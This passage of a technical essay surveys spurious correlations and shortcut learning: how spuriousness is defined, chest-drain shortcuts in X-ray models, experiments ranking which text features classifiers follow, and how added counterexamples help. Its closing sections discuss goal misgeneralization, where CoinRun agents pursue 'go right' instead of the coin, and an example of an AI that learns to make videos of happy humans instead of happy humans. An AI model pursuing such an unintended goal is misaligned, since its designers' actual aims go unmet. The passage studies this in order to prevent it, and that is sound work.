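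They define the *spuriousness* of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. For the four rules that fit the cow and camel photographs, this gives:

| Rule behind the labels | Necessity of grass | Sufficiency of grass | Spuriousness of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if cow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every combination of 0 and 1 appears for the necessity and sufficiency of grass. Necessity depends on the label a cow on sand would get, and sufficiency depends on the label a camel on grass would get. The training data contain neither case, so they don't constrain either number.

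If the label is 1 only when both the cow and the grass are present, each feature has a spuriousness of 1 even though the label depends on it. The same is true of the word "not". Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict for language, because context can alter the effect of almost any word. But the distinction matters in practice. They report that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, as expected if the right answer depends on that feature.

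Testing whether a model relies too much on one feature requires changing something else, and that change can introduce other problems. In one experiment, a language model judged pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one does not guarantee the other. It got 93.6% right on pairs from the same collection as its training data, but only 56.2% on a set written to test whether it relied too much on shared words. That set also used grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data. Similarly, a cow pasted into a picture may have odd edges or the wrong shadow, and an annotator or a model might respond to those.

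### By stability

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we have no reason to think that it will continue as it has so far. Puli and colleagues make the idea exact in *Nuisances via Negativa*. They consider a family of settings $D$, such as places or years, in which the data follow

$$p_D(y, z, x^*, x) = p(y, x^*)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, x^*).$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x$ is the whole input, $x^*$ is the stable feature and $z$ is the *nuisance*, the paper's term for the spurious feature. Only the middle factor has the subscript $D$, so only the relation between the nuisance and the label varies across settings.

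In the photographs, let $x^*$ be the animal and $z$ the ground. The probability of grass given the label 1 is 1 in the training data, but it might be 0.7 on a farm by the sea, and the ground would then be the nuisance. We can also let $x^*$ be the ground and $z$ the animal. The probability of a cow given the label 1 is again 1 in training, and it might be 0.7 in a region where camels graze on grass. The training source belongs to both families. We observe no variation in a single setting, so calling the ground unstable is a prediction about other settings.

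Knowing that cows sometimes stand on beaches lets us predict only that the animal and the ground will not always occur together. When a cow on sand turns up, one of the two features must stop matching the label. It is the ground if the label is 1 and the animal if the label is 0. Predicting that the ground will be the unstable feature therefore means predicting that the labels will follow the animal, which is a claim about the designer or the annotator. When the two features are perfectly correlated, we cannot judge which is stable without relying on intent or cause.

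Eisenstein describes an argument that connects stability with cause. Complex systems usually consist of separate parts, and a change of setting tends to alter only a few of them. For example, it is easier to imagine a group of restaurant reviewers who dislike pizza than a group who use "amazing" as a criticism. Likewise, photographers' habits probably vary more than the way annotators read a picture. This is a good reason to expect that features will be less stable if they do not cause the label, although someone still has to know which features cause it.

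The connection between cause and stability has exceptions. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not change the moonlight, so the correlation between them is spurious by cause, but it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. They also note that no correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so requiring stability everywhere would make every feature spurious. Anyone who defines "spurious" by stability therefore has to say which settings count.

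### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a *chest drain*, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then recorded which cases in the test set had one.

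The researchers scored the network by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. It scored 0.87 on collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 on those with drains and 0.77 on those without. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, an untreated collapsed lung is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign.

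The correlation was incomplete. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, and the network's poor performance on the other 20% revealed the problem. If every collapsed lung in the collection had had a drain, the test set would have contained no untreated cases on which the network could do badly.

Whether the drain is spurious by intent depends on what the user wants the model to do. It is spurious for an emergency doctor who wants to find untreated collapsed lungs. A hospital manager who wants to count last year's treated patients could use the same images and labels, and a model that detects drains would suit that purpose.

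Causation does not clearly separate the drain from the dark band of air on the X-ray, because both are effects of the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain non-causal because it is a treatment, but the band of air did not cause these lungs to collapse either. The drain is a less direct effect, since doctors insert it after diagnosing the disease. The strict definition would count both features as spurious, while Eisenstein's reversed test would count neither as spurious.

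The label can also differ from the disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the ChestX-ray14 labels come from radiologists' written reports, without a check of each image, and that some images taken after treatment have positive labels. Suppose a radiologist sees a drain and mentions the pneumothorax it treats, and a program turns the report into a positive label. The drain is then one of the causes of the label, so it isn't spurious by the causal definition.

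Whether a feature is stable depends on which settings we compare. If every hospital uses drains equally often after a diagnosis, drains could look stable in a comparison between hospitals. They will look unstable in a comparison between patients before and after treatment, because nobody has a drain before treatment. Both comparisons are fair tests of stability, but the emergency doctor, whose patients have not yet been treated, has reason to care about the second.

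In this case, then, whether the feature is spurious depends mostly on intent. Intent determines whether the label should stand for the disease or for the report, and which settings matter. Once the emergency doctor has explained the purpose, facts about patients settle whether a drain detector would serve it.

Earlier studies had found that models detected pneumothorax with different accuracy in men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested this in a second collection of X-rays, where drains were more common in one sex than the other. The difference was clear in the original data but no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the presence of drains, and they attribute a large part of it to the drain shortcut. Someone who regards unequal accuracy as a harm could also call the drain spurious for that reason, whatever its cause.

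### When the designer never decided

If the designer's intent determines which feature is spurious, a harder problem is that the designer may never have thought about the inputs on which the features differ. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, gives the example of a very capable AI system that learns its goal from videos of happy humans. Both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" fit the videos, and a system with the second goal might fill the universe with recordings.

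Intent does settle the matter here. The designers may never have imagined a universe full of recordings, but they would reject it at once if someone described it. An intention can cover cases that nobody has considered. For example, someone who asks for a glass of water does not want seawater, even if they never thought about seawater.

But "make humans happy" can itself mean two things. The people in the videos presumably feel content and also have lives that are going well. A drug that kept people content while their lives went badly would separate the two, and the designers might not know whether it made people happy, or might disagree.

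*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a historical example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. Permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed, so the choice between these signs made no difference. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again, so the heart could stop without the other signs following. Suppose a doctor in 1880 had labelled 1,000 patients as dead or alive. The doctor may have had no view on whether the heart was the intended feature or a spurious one that happened to go with the state of the brain, and in that case the question has no answer.

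Suppose a designer has settled views on only some inputs. We can describe the designer's intent with a partial rule $g$ that labels those inputs and no others. The animal rule and the background rule both agree with $g$ on the training data. If $g$ labels a cow on sand 1, the background is spurious by intent. If $g$ labels neither a cow on sand nor a camel on grass, neither feature is spurious by intent.

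The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, which Kripke defines as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kripke's sceptic suggests that a person asked for 68 + 57 should answer 5 to be faithful to what they meant by "plus". All their past sums fit both addition and another function that gives 5 here. Goodman's puzzle about grue concerned which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition.

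Saying that the person was following a general instruction, such as counting out two heaps of marbles together, does not answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Kripke also rejects the reply that the person would have answered 125 if asked. He objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, that some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and that what someone would say is not always what they should say. The same arguments apply to a designer who wrote "label the animal". The sceptic can suggest that "animal" meant the animal in familiar places and the ground everywhere else.

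If the sceptic is right, no intention covers cases beyond those someone has already dealt with. But the same would be true of the meaning of every word, including "cause", "setting" and "grass". Definitions by cause and by stability also use words, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt definitions by intent. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, we count people as meaning plus when their answers agree with those of their community. By that standard, a designer who asks for cows also means cows on sand, since nearly everyone would call a cow on a beach a cow. The standard is harder to apply to the doctor in 1880, because no community yet had a practice for patients whose hearts had stopped for an hour and would start again.

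In practice, a designer who has no view can form one. Suppose someone shows the designer a photograph of a cow on sand and asks which label it should have. The designer may have had that label in mind all along or may decide only then. The difference hardly matters for training, because either way the designer now wants the model to learn that label.

I think this reply is right, but a newly made decision adds to $g$ rather than revealing what the original 1,000 labels meant. Different designers could reasonably add different things, and the same designer might answer differently depending on which cases they saw first.

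Deciding how to label cows on sand doesn't settle how to label camels on grass, so the designer might end up with a rule that is neither "cow" nor "grass". Lawmakers did roughly this when they defined death. Most US states have adopted a model law under which a person is dead if either their circulation and breathing or all the functions of their brain have irreversibly stopped. In the cow and camel table, this corresponds to "1 if either". Franklin and colleagues expect the definition would have to change again if doctors learned to repair brains.

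## Experiments with complete correlation: which feature models follow

A trained classifier returns a label for every input, even a cow on sand, which its designer may never have considered. If cows and grass always appeared together in its training data, the labels fit either answer, so its choice must come from its inductive bias.

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 1980 that every learner needs such a bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his list of useful biases, which includes a preference for simplicity, knowledge of where the data came from, and the intended use of what the system learns. Designers can supply the last two on purpose. But neural networks also have biases that nobody chose, which researchers have to identify by experiment.

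### The conflict test

Researchers usually train a model on data in which two features always agree, then test it on inputs where the features conflict, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. They can build this test only because they already know what the two features are.

The test must include both kinds of conflict input because four rules fit the training data. Suppose a model gives every answer at odds of about 150 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 5 *nats*. In the table below, +5 means the model gives the answer that fits the animal, and −5 means it gives the answer that fits the ground.

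| Rule the model learned | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if cow | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 1 if grass | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 if both | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| 1 if either | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The average separates the first two rules from the last two, but it is also 0 for a model that always returns the same label.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrow the test from psychology. In their illustration, a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and then has to name a green circle. People tend to go by shape when they learn the names of objects, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect most people to say "fep". They define a learner's *feature-level bias* as

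$$\text{FLB} = \text{accuracy on conflict inputs} - 0.5,$$

where an answer is correct if it fits the feature that the experimenters have chosen as the true one. The value is 0.5 for a learner that always follows that feature, −0.5 for one that always follows the other, and 0 for one with no preference.

They first checked the protocol on points in a plane, using the two coordinates as the features. Both coordinates had the same scale and the same amount of noise, so a learner should not favor either one. Accuracy on the conflict inputs was at chance, as expected if the test measures a preference between features.

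A learner's bias also affects how many features it uses. Suppose we add camels on grass, labelled 0, to the training data and test the model on cows on sand. The rules "1 if cow" and "1 if both" still fit the training data. A learner that prefers rules with few features will answer 1. A learner that goes by overall similarity could give either answer, because a cow on sand has the same animal as the photographs labelled 1 and the same ground as some of those labelled 0. Dasgupta and colleagues call this reliance on similarity *exemplar bias*. They measure it by how much accuracy falls compared with a control in which sand never appears in training, so that both kinds of learner should answer 1. On two-dimensional data, a linear model showed no exemplar bias and a similarity-based method showed a lot. Neural networks fell in between, and larger networks showed more of it.

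### Colours, shapes and faces

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, trained image networks on artificial datasets in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks came to represent one feature more strongly than the other. A linear classifier could already read the favoured feature more easily before training, when the network's weights were still random, so the preference existed before the network had seen any label.

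A year later, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca et al., 2021) compared three very different designs: a simple feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All three favoured cues in a similar order. Colour was a strong cue in DSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes. In UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the networks generally relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

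None of the three facial cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on data like the training set. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. A conflict test compares only the features its designers think of, so a model that seems to prefer gender to age may be relying partly on another feature that was correlated with both.

The agreement between designs has limits, since a convolutional network would not have sorted Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons by location.

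### Thirty-seven features of text

These image experiments compared a few cues at a time. A 2026 study extended the approach to 37 text features and tested whether a single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, could predict which of any two features a classifier would follow.

Each feature has two values. For example, a passage can be in Spanish or English, with or without computer code, hedged or confident, dishonest or truthful. Some features are small fixed marks, such as a particular emoji. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the study could build all four combinations of values for 663 of them. It trained classifiers on each of those pairs in both orientations, for a total of 1,326 contests. For instance, a classifier might learn to separate Spanish code from English prose in one orientation, and English code from Spanish prose in the other.

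Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features. The topics for both classes came from the same list, so a passage's topic did not indicate its class.

The classifiers were based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and were trained in two main ways. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the language model's own weights until it gives the right label. The prompt asked only whether a passage belonged to category X or Y, so the category names did not reveal what distinguished the categories. A *probe* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a linear classifier on its *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it reads. The main probe used the average activations over the whole passage.

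On the conflict passages, the study averaged the log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B, as in the table of four rules. It then looked for strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ such that this average, $d_{AB}$, satisfies

$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

The Elo ratings of chess players work similarly. If one feature has a strength of 8 and another a strength of 3, a classifier trained on both should favour the first by 5 nats. The formula has to fit the results of 663 pairs with only 37 numbers. The study tested it by leaving out each pair in turn, fitting the strengths to the rest, and predicting the result for the missing pair.

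| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to pairs left out (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C when A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

If the winners were random, the last two rows would both be about 50%. Length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner at most about half the time, so they do not explain the ranking. A predictor based only on which words occur in the passages was right about 67% of the time, but features such as language naturally differ in vocabulary.

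The strongest features included language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Both run through the entire passage. Among the weakest were lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI.

In one contest, all the lies in the training data were emotional in tone and all the truths were unemotional. The classifier was then tested on a passage in flat prose in which every sentence was false, including one that attributed the tides to clockwork engines installed under the Atlantic by Emperor Neptune VII. It gave the passage the label that unemotional, truthful text had in training, at odds of about 270 to 1. This is a serious problem for anyone building a lie detector from examples in which the lies also differ from the truths in some more obvious way.

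Fine-tuning gave all of these weak features more strength in Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The improvement was large for harmful advice but smaller for the others.

The ranking was also similar in other language models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the study compared it with rankings from Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and two larger Qwen3 models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

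These results warrant some caution. A person designed the experiments and wrote them up, but AI systems did much of the work, partly through an automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The author considers the write-up slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The author read the experimental designs and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

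The study's main caveat is how the passages were generated. If the language model that wrote them understated the lies, lying would look weak because of the writing. To test this, the study made the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence of a lying passage an outrageous lie. On average, this moved fine-tuned classifiers 3.7 nats towards the losing feature and probes only 0.22. It reversed 58% of the closest fine-tuning contests, but none of the decisive ones, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats. Understated writing may therefore explain some of the close results, but probably not why lying ranks so low.

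### Why a probe follows the larger signal

For the probe, the study can largely explain the ranking. Suppose the first feature shifts a passage's average activations by $u$ or $-u$ from a baseline $m$, depending on its value, and the second shifts them by $v$ or $-v$. During training the features always agree, so one class is centred on $m + u + v$ and the other on $m - u - v$. A simple probe measures how far a passage lies along the line between the two centres, in the direction $u + v$. For a conflict passage, where the first feature has its first value and the second its second, the position relative to the baseline is $u - v$, and the score is

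$$(u - v)\cdot(u + v) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. Its margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature, as the formula for strength requires. This is also why changing the background's units changed the linear model's prediction for a cow on sand.

The derivation assumes that the effects of the two features add up, which is only roughly true in a real language model. Even so, for the probe, the size of the shift was a good predictor of the strengths of very different features, including capital letters and random strings of characters.

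The labels play a modest part in this. They sort the passages into classes for the probe, and the classes are the same for both features. The sizes of $u$ and $v$ come from the passages and the language model's earlier training.

Fine-tuning is harder to explain because it changes the activations. One likely factor is how fast the network learns each feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of data and training, that a network learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one early in training if the spurious feature is stronger. The proof assumes incomplete correlation, where later examples can still correct the network. A head start should matter more when the correlation is complete, because once the network uses the faster feature to classify every training example correctly with high confidence,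 gradient descent has almost no error left to reduce, and the slower feature may never catch up.

When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs failed. In these runs, the model gave the same label to nearly every input and so used neither feature.

### Did the data favour the winner?

Since language beats most other features in five different models, one could object that the data may have favoured language after all, and that the models merely detected this. In support of this objection, a comparison of 89 image classifiers found that their reliance on spurious features was highly correlated from model to model, and concluded that training data influence this reliance far more than training methods do.

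The inputs affect which feature a model learns. A Spanish passage is Spanish in nearly every word, whereas a lie may occupy one sentence, and most models will learn the more pervasive feature first. That feature is easier to detect, but it fits the labels no better than the other.

If the data alone settled which feature the labels follow, the answer should also stay the same when we keep the data and change the learner. In several cases it did not:

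- Fine-tuning and probing produced noticeably different rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The two methods disagreed most about the small fixed marks and the features related to safety.
- The ranking of some features depended on which layer of the language model the probe used. Language was strong in the first layers and especially the last, but weak in the middle. Whether a passage argues for a thesis had the opposite pattern.
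- When two features were nearly tied, fine-tuning again on the same data sometimes reversed the winner.

The last result is the clearest because neither the data nor the method had changed. Training settings can also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks learned qualitatively different features depending on whether the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient descent step, was large or small.

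Other changes made little difference. When the study put its task in chat format, fine-tuned models followed the same feature in 91 of 100 pairs. Models trained on preferences between better and worse answers also followed the same feature when the two features differed widely in strength. Which feature a model follows therefore does not vary freely from learner to learner. But all these language models are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text by gradient descent, so they probably share many biases. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the data than agreement between unrelated learners would be.

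The leave-one-out test also counts against the objection. In more than 90% of cases, someone could have used results from other pairs to predict the winner correctly before training any classifier on the pair in question.

Reversing the orientation sometimes changed which feature the model learned. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the two classes were confident, happy passages and hedged, sad passages, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident, sad passages and hedged, happy passages. The learned feature also changed with orientation when sycophancy was paired with hedging. Such changes were uncommon and occurred almost only with fine-tuning, and the study found no conclusive explanation for them.

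The reversals are weaker evidence against the objection than the repeated runs. Reversing the orientation changes the passages, so a defender of the objection could say that each set favoured a different feature. But they would then have to explain why happy and confident passages are evidence for mood while sad and confident ones are evidence for confidence, although both features predict the label perfectly in each set. The reversals also show that one strength per feature cannot fully explain the results, because the formula predicts the same winner in both orientations.

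### Naming the feature in the prompt

The study also tested prompts that told the model which feature to use. For example, if the classifier was meant to sort passages by how many figures they contained, the prompt stated that criterion and told the model to ignore everything else. The study compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form.

With fine-tuning, naming a feature in the prompt moved the model towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of pair and named feature. This also happened in most cases where the model had favoured the other feature, though it did not always move far enough to follow the named one. The model followed some of the strongest features less when the prompt named them, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for difficult features such as lying.

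The instruction hardly changed the probe results, although it came before the passage and could have affected how the language model processed it. The activations for the passage barely changed. The instruction seems to affect the model's answer more than its internal representation of the text.

The passages and labels were the same with both prompts, so the missing premise came from the instruction. The language model could use the instruction because it had already learned English, but a network that started from random weights could not have used it.

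### The winner need not be the intended feature

A conflict test shows which feature a model follows, but not which one its designers intended. For example, one team may want to detect lies and another to detect emotional writing, yet both could collect the same data, in which every lie is emotional and every true statement is flat in tone. A model that follows tone would suit only the second team.

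Feature strengths can still serve as a warning. A team that wants a model to detect lies can expect it to follow many other features instead if they accompany the lies throughout the training data, so the team should look for such features before training. But the stronger feature is not always the spurious one. Language is the strongest feature, and it is the right one for a team that wants to sort documents by language.

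The best way to generalise also depends on the application. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a learner that goes by similarity does badly on new combinations of familiar features. A learner that applies a simple rule everywhere may do badly when the data contain many rare exceptions.

A person who calls the green circle a "fep" is also relying on an inductive bias. But whoever made up the word probably has the same bias towards shape, so the guess is some evidence of what they meant by it. A network's preference for colour is not evidence of what designers intend unless we have reason to think they share it.

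## Experiments that add counterexamples in measured amounts

With accurate labels, one cow on sand and one camel on grass are enough to identify the animal rule among the four rules that fit the original photographs. A network trained with these two counterexamples added may still classify by background. The number of counterexamples needed to identify the rule can therefore be smaller than the number at which a trained network begins to use it. Several experiments have measured this gap by raising the share of counterexamples from zero.

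### Grammar or surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran an early experiment of this kind on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They created 20 classification tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". In the basic version of each task, the two features agreed on every training sentence. One sentence with the label 1 was "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". Changing "the vase" to "some vase" makes it a counterexample, because the main verb still ends in "-ing" but the sentence no longer contains "the".

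In other versions, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100) with counterexamples. The counterexamples filled both empty cells, and their labels always followed the grammar. A program generated the sentences and labels together, so there were no annotation errors, and even 10 counterexamples were more than enough to rule out the surface feature.

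In practice, the number of counterexamples needed depended on the amount of text used in *pretraining*, the general training that comes before training on a specific task. The researchers pretrained their own versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

| Words in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
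|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

The models that relied on surface features could usually detect the grammatical ones. In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, nearly all the models learned to use it, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the grammatical features. So most of the gap came from which feature a model used, not from which features it could recognise.

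These figures pool all 20 tasks, which differed a good deal. When grammar competed with sentence length, most models went by grammar even without counterexamples. Capitalisation had a much stronger influence. When it competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the public model needed 0.1% counterexamples, and the models with 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%. At 1%, the model with 1 million words had stopped following the capitals but had not learned the verb rule.

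Newer models may need fewer counterexamples, since subtle features such as lying were stronger in the larger model in the 2026 study of 37 text features. But that study used only perfectly correlated features, so finding out how many fewer would require adding counterexamples in the same graded amounts.

### A coin that sometimes moves

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error to collect rewards, which serve roughly the same purpose as labels do for a classifier. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they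 later put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further.

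These failures are easy to miscount because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected a moved coin in 59.13% of new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental collisions by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

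How far the coin moves also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Moving the goal was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept using location until the region was quite large, although the cheese was often not in the corner. This was probably because heading for the corner brought the agent close to the cheese anyway, so it lost little reward by pursuing the wrong goal.

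The coin in the original levels also stood next to a wall, so "go to the wall" was a third goal that fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its *critic*, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different goals from the same levels, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

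### Why a network may not use the counterexamples it has

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied the delay in a setting simple enough to analyse. Each input is a string of $+1$s and $-1$s. The intended feature is the product of, say, ten of these numbers, and it always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of four others, and it matches the label in a share $\lambda$ of examples, so the share of counterexamples is $1-\lambda$. A product of ten numbers is harder to learn than a product of four, because changing any one number reverses the answer.

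Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. The best it can do is to give that feature's answer with confidence $\lambda$. Its error is then $1-\lambda$ on a matching example and $\lambda$ on a counterexample. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to these errors, and both kinds of example push the network towards the intended feature, which is right on all of them. Adding up the pushes gives

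$$\underbrace{\lambda\,(1-\lambda)}_{\text{matching examples}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\,\lambda}_{\text{counterexamples}} = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

If the two features were unrelated, $\lambda$ would be 0.5 and the total would be 0.5. The correlation therefore multiplies the push by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$:

| Share of counterexamples | Push towards the intended feature, relative to no correlation |
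|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 0% | 0 |

A single counterexample still pushes the network much harder than a matching example does, 19 times as hard when counterexamples make up 5% of the data. But counterexamples are few, and matching examples hardly push at all because the network already gets them right using the spurious feature. The formula describes the moment when the network has fully learned the spurious feature and barely started learning the intended one. The slowdown eases as the network learns the intended feature.

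In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the time needed to learn the intended feature changed little until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the intended feature slowed learning noticeably.

With an endless supply of fresh examples, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even when $\lambda$ was 0.99. With a fixed training set, many runs never learned it well, and memorisation is a likely reason. A network that repeatedly sees the same 50 mismatched photographs can learn "1 if grass, except in these 50 pictures". This rule makes no errors on the training data, so gradient descent has nothing left to correct. The rule would fail on fresh counterexamples, but a fixed training set never supplies any. The linear model of Puli, Zhang and colleagues memorised in a similar way, using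 its columns of random noise.

The odds calculation compares only two designers, one who follows the animal and one who follows the ground, so it leaves out such rules. Nobody would expect a designer to follow the ground except in 50 particular photographs, but for a large network, storing 50 photographs may be easier than learning to recognise a cow.

Pretraining helped with images as it did with grammar. Qiu and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined a car or truck with a second, simpler image, such as a handwritten digit. The strength and simplicity of the spurious feature affected networks pretrained on other photographs much less than networks that started from random weights. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights failed to learn to recognize the bird at all. Both kinds of network saw the same counterexamples, so the improvement came from pretraining.

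### Giving counterexamples more weight

If counterexamples push too weakly because they are rare, an obvious remedy is to give each one more weight. In the table with 950 matching photographs and 50 mismatched ones, multiplying the penalty on each mismatched photograph by 19 would give the two groups equal total weight. This would restore the push in the formula above to its full strength.

To do this, someone has to know which photographs are the counterexamples. When nobody has recorded that, some methods treat a first model's mistakes as the counterexamples. Qiu and colleagues found that this worked when the spurious feature was far easier to learn than the intended one, as in several standard benchmarks. On two harder datasets, the first model learned both features at the same time, and its mistakes were a poor guide to the counterexamples. Of the examples that were either mistakes or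 real counterexamples, fewer than half were both. After retraining with extra weight on the mistakes, the model's accuracy in the worst-performing group was 42% on one dataset and 53% on the other, about what guessing would give.

With no counterexamples at all, these methods have nothing to work on. If $M$ is the set of matching examples, $C$ the set of counterexamples and $w$ the extra weight, the training procedure minimises

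$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + w \sum_{i \in C} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)\Big].$$

A designer with one counterexample among 1,000 photographs could give it a weight of 999, but when $C$ is empty, the second sum is 0 for every value of $w$. Giving more weight to a first model's mistakes does not help either, because they must all be photographs of cows on grass or camels on sand. The animal rule and the background rule both classify those photographs correctly, so the extra weight favours neither rule.

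### Searching for the levels that matter

In reinforcement learning, designers can often generate new situations instead of reweighting old ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, in response to the CoinRun results. They first prove that ordinary training can fail when counterexamples are rare. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes, and rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then earns, on average, at most $\alpha$ less than the best possible agent. Suppose also that training may stop at any agent whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training may stop at the agent that always goes to the corner.

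This agent may do very badly after training. If a share $\beta$ of the mazes in use have the cheese elsewhere, and going to the corner gives a loss of more than $C$ in each of them, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, an agent that lost at most 0.005 in training would lose more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows only that such an agent can pass training. Whether training tends to produce one depends on inductive bias.

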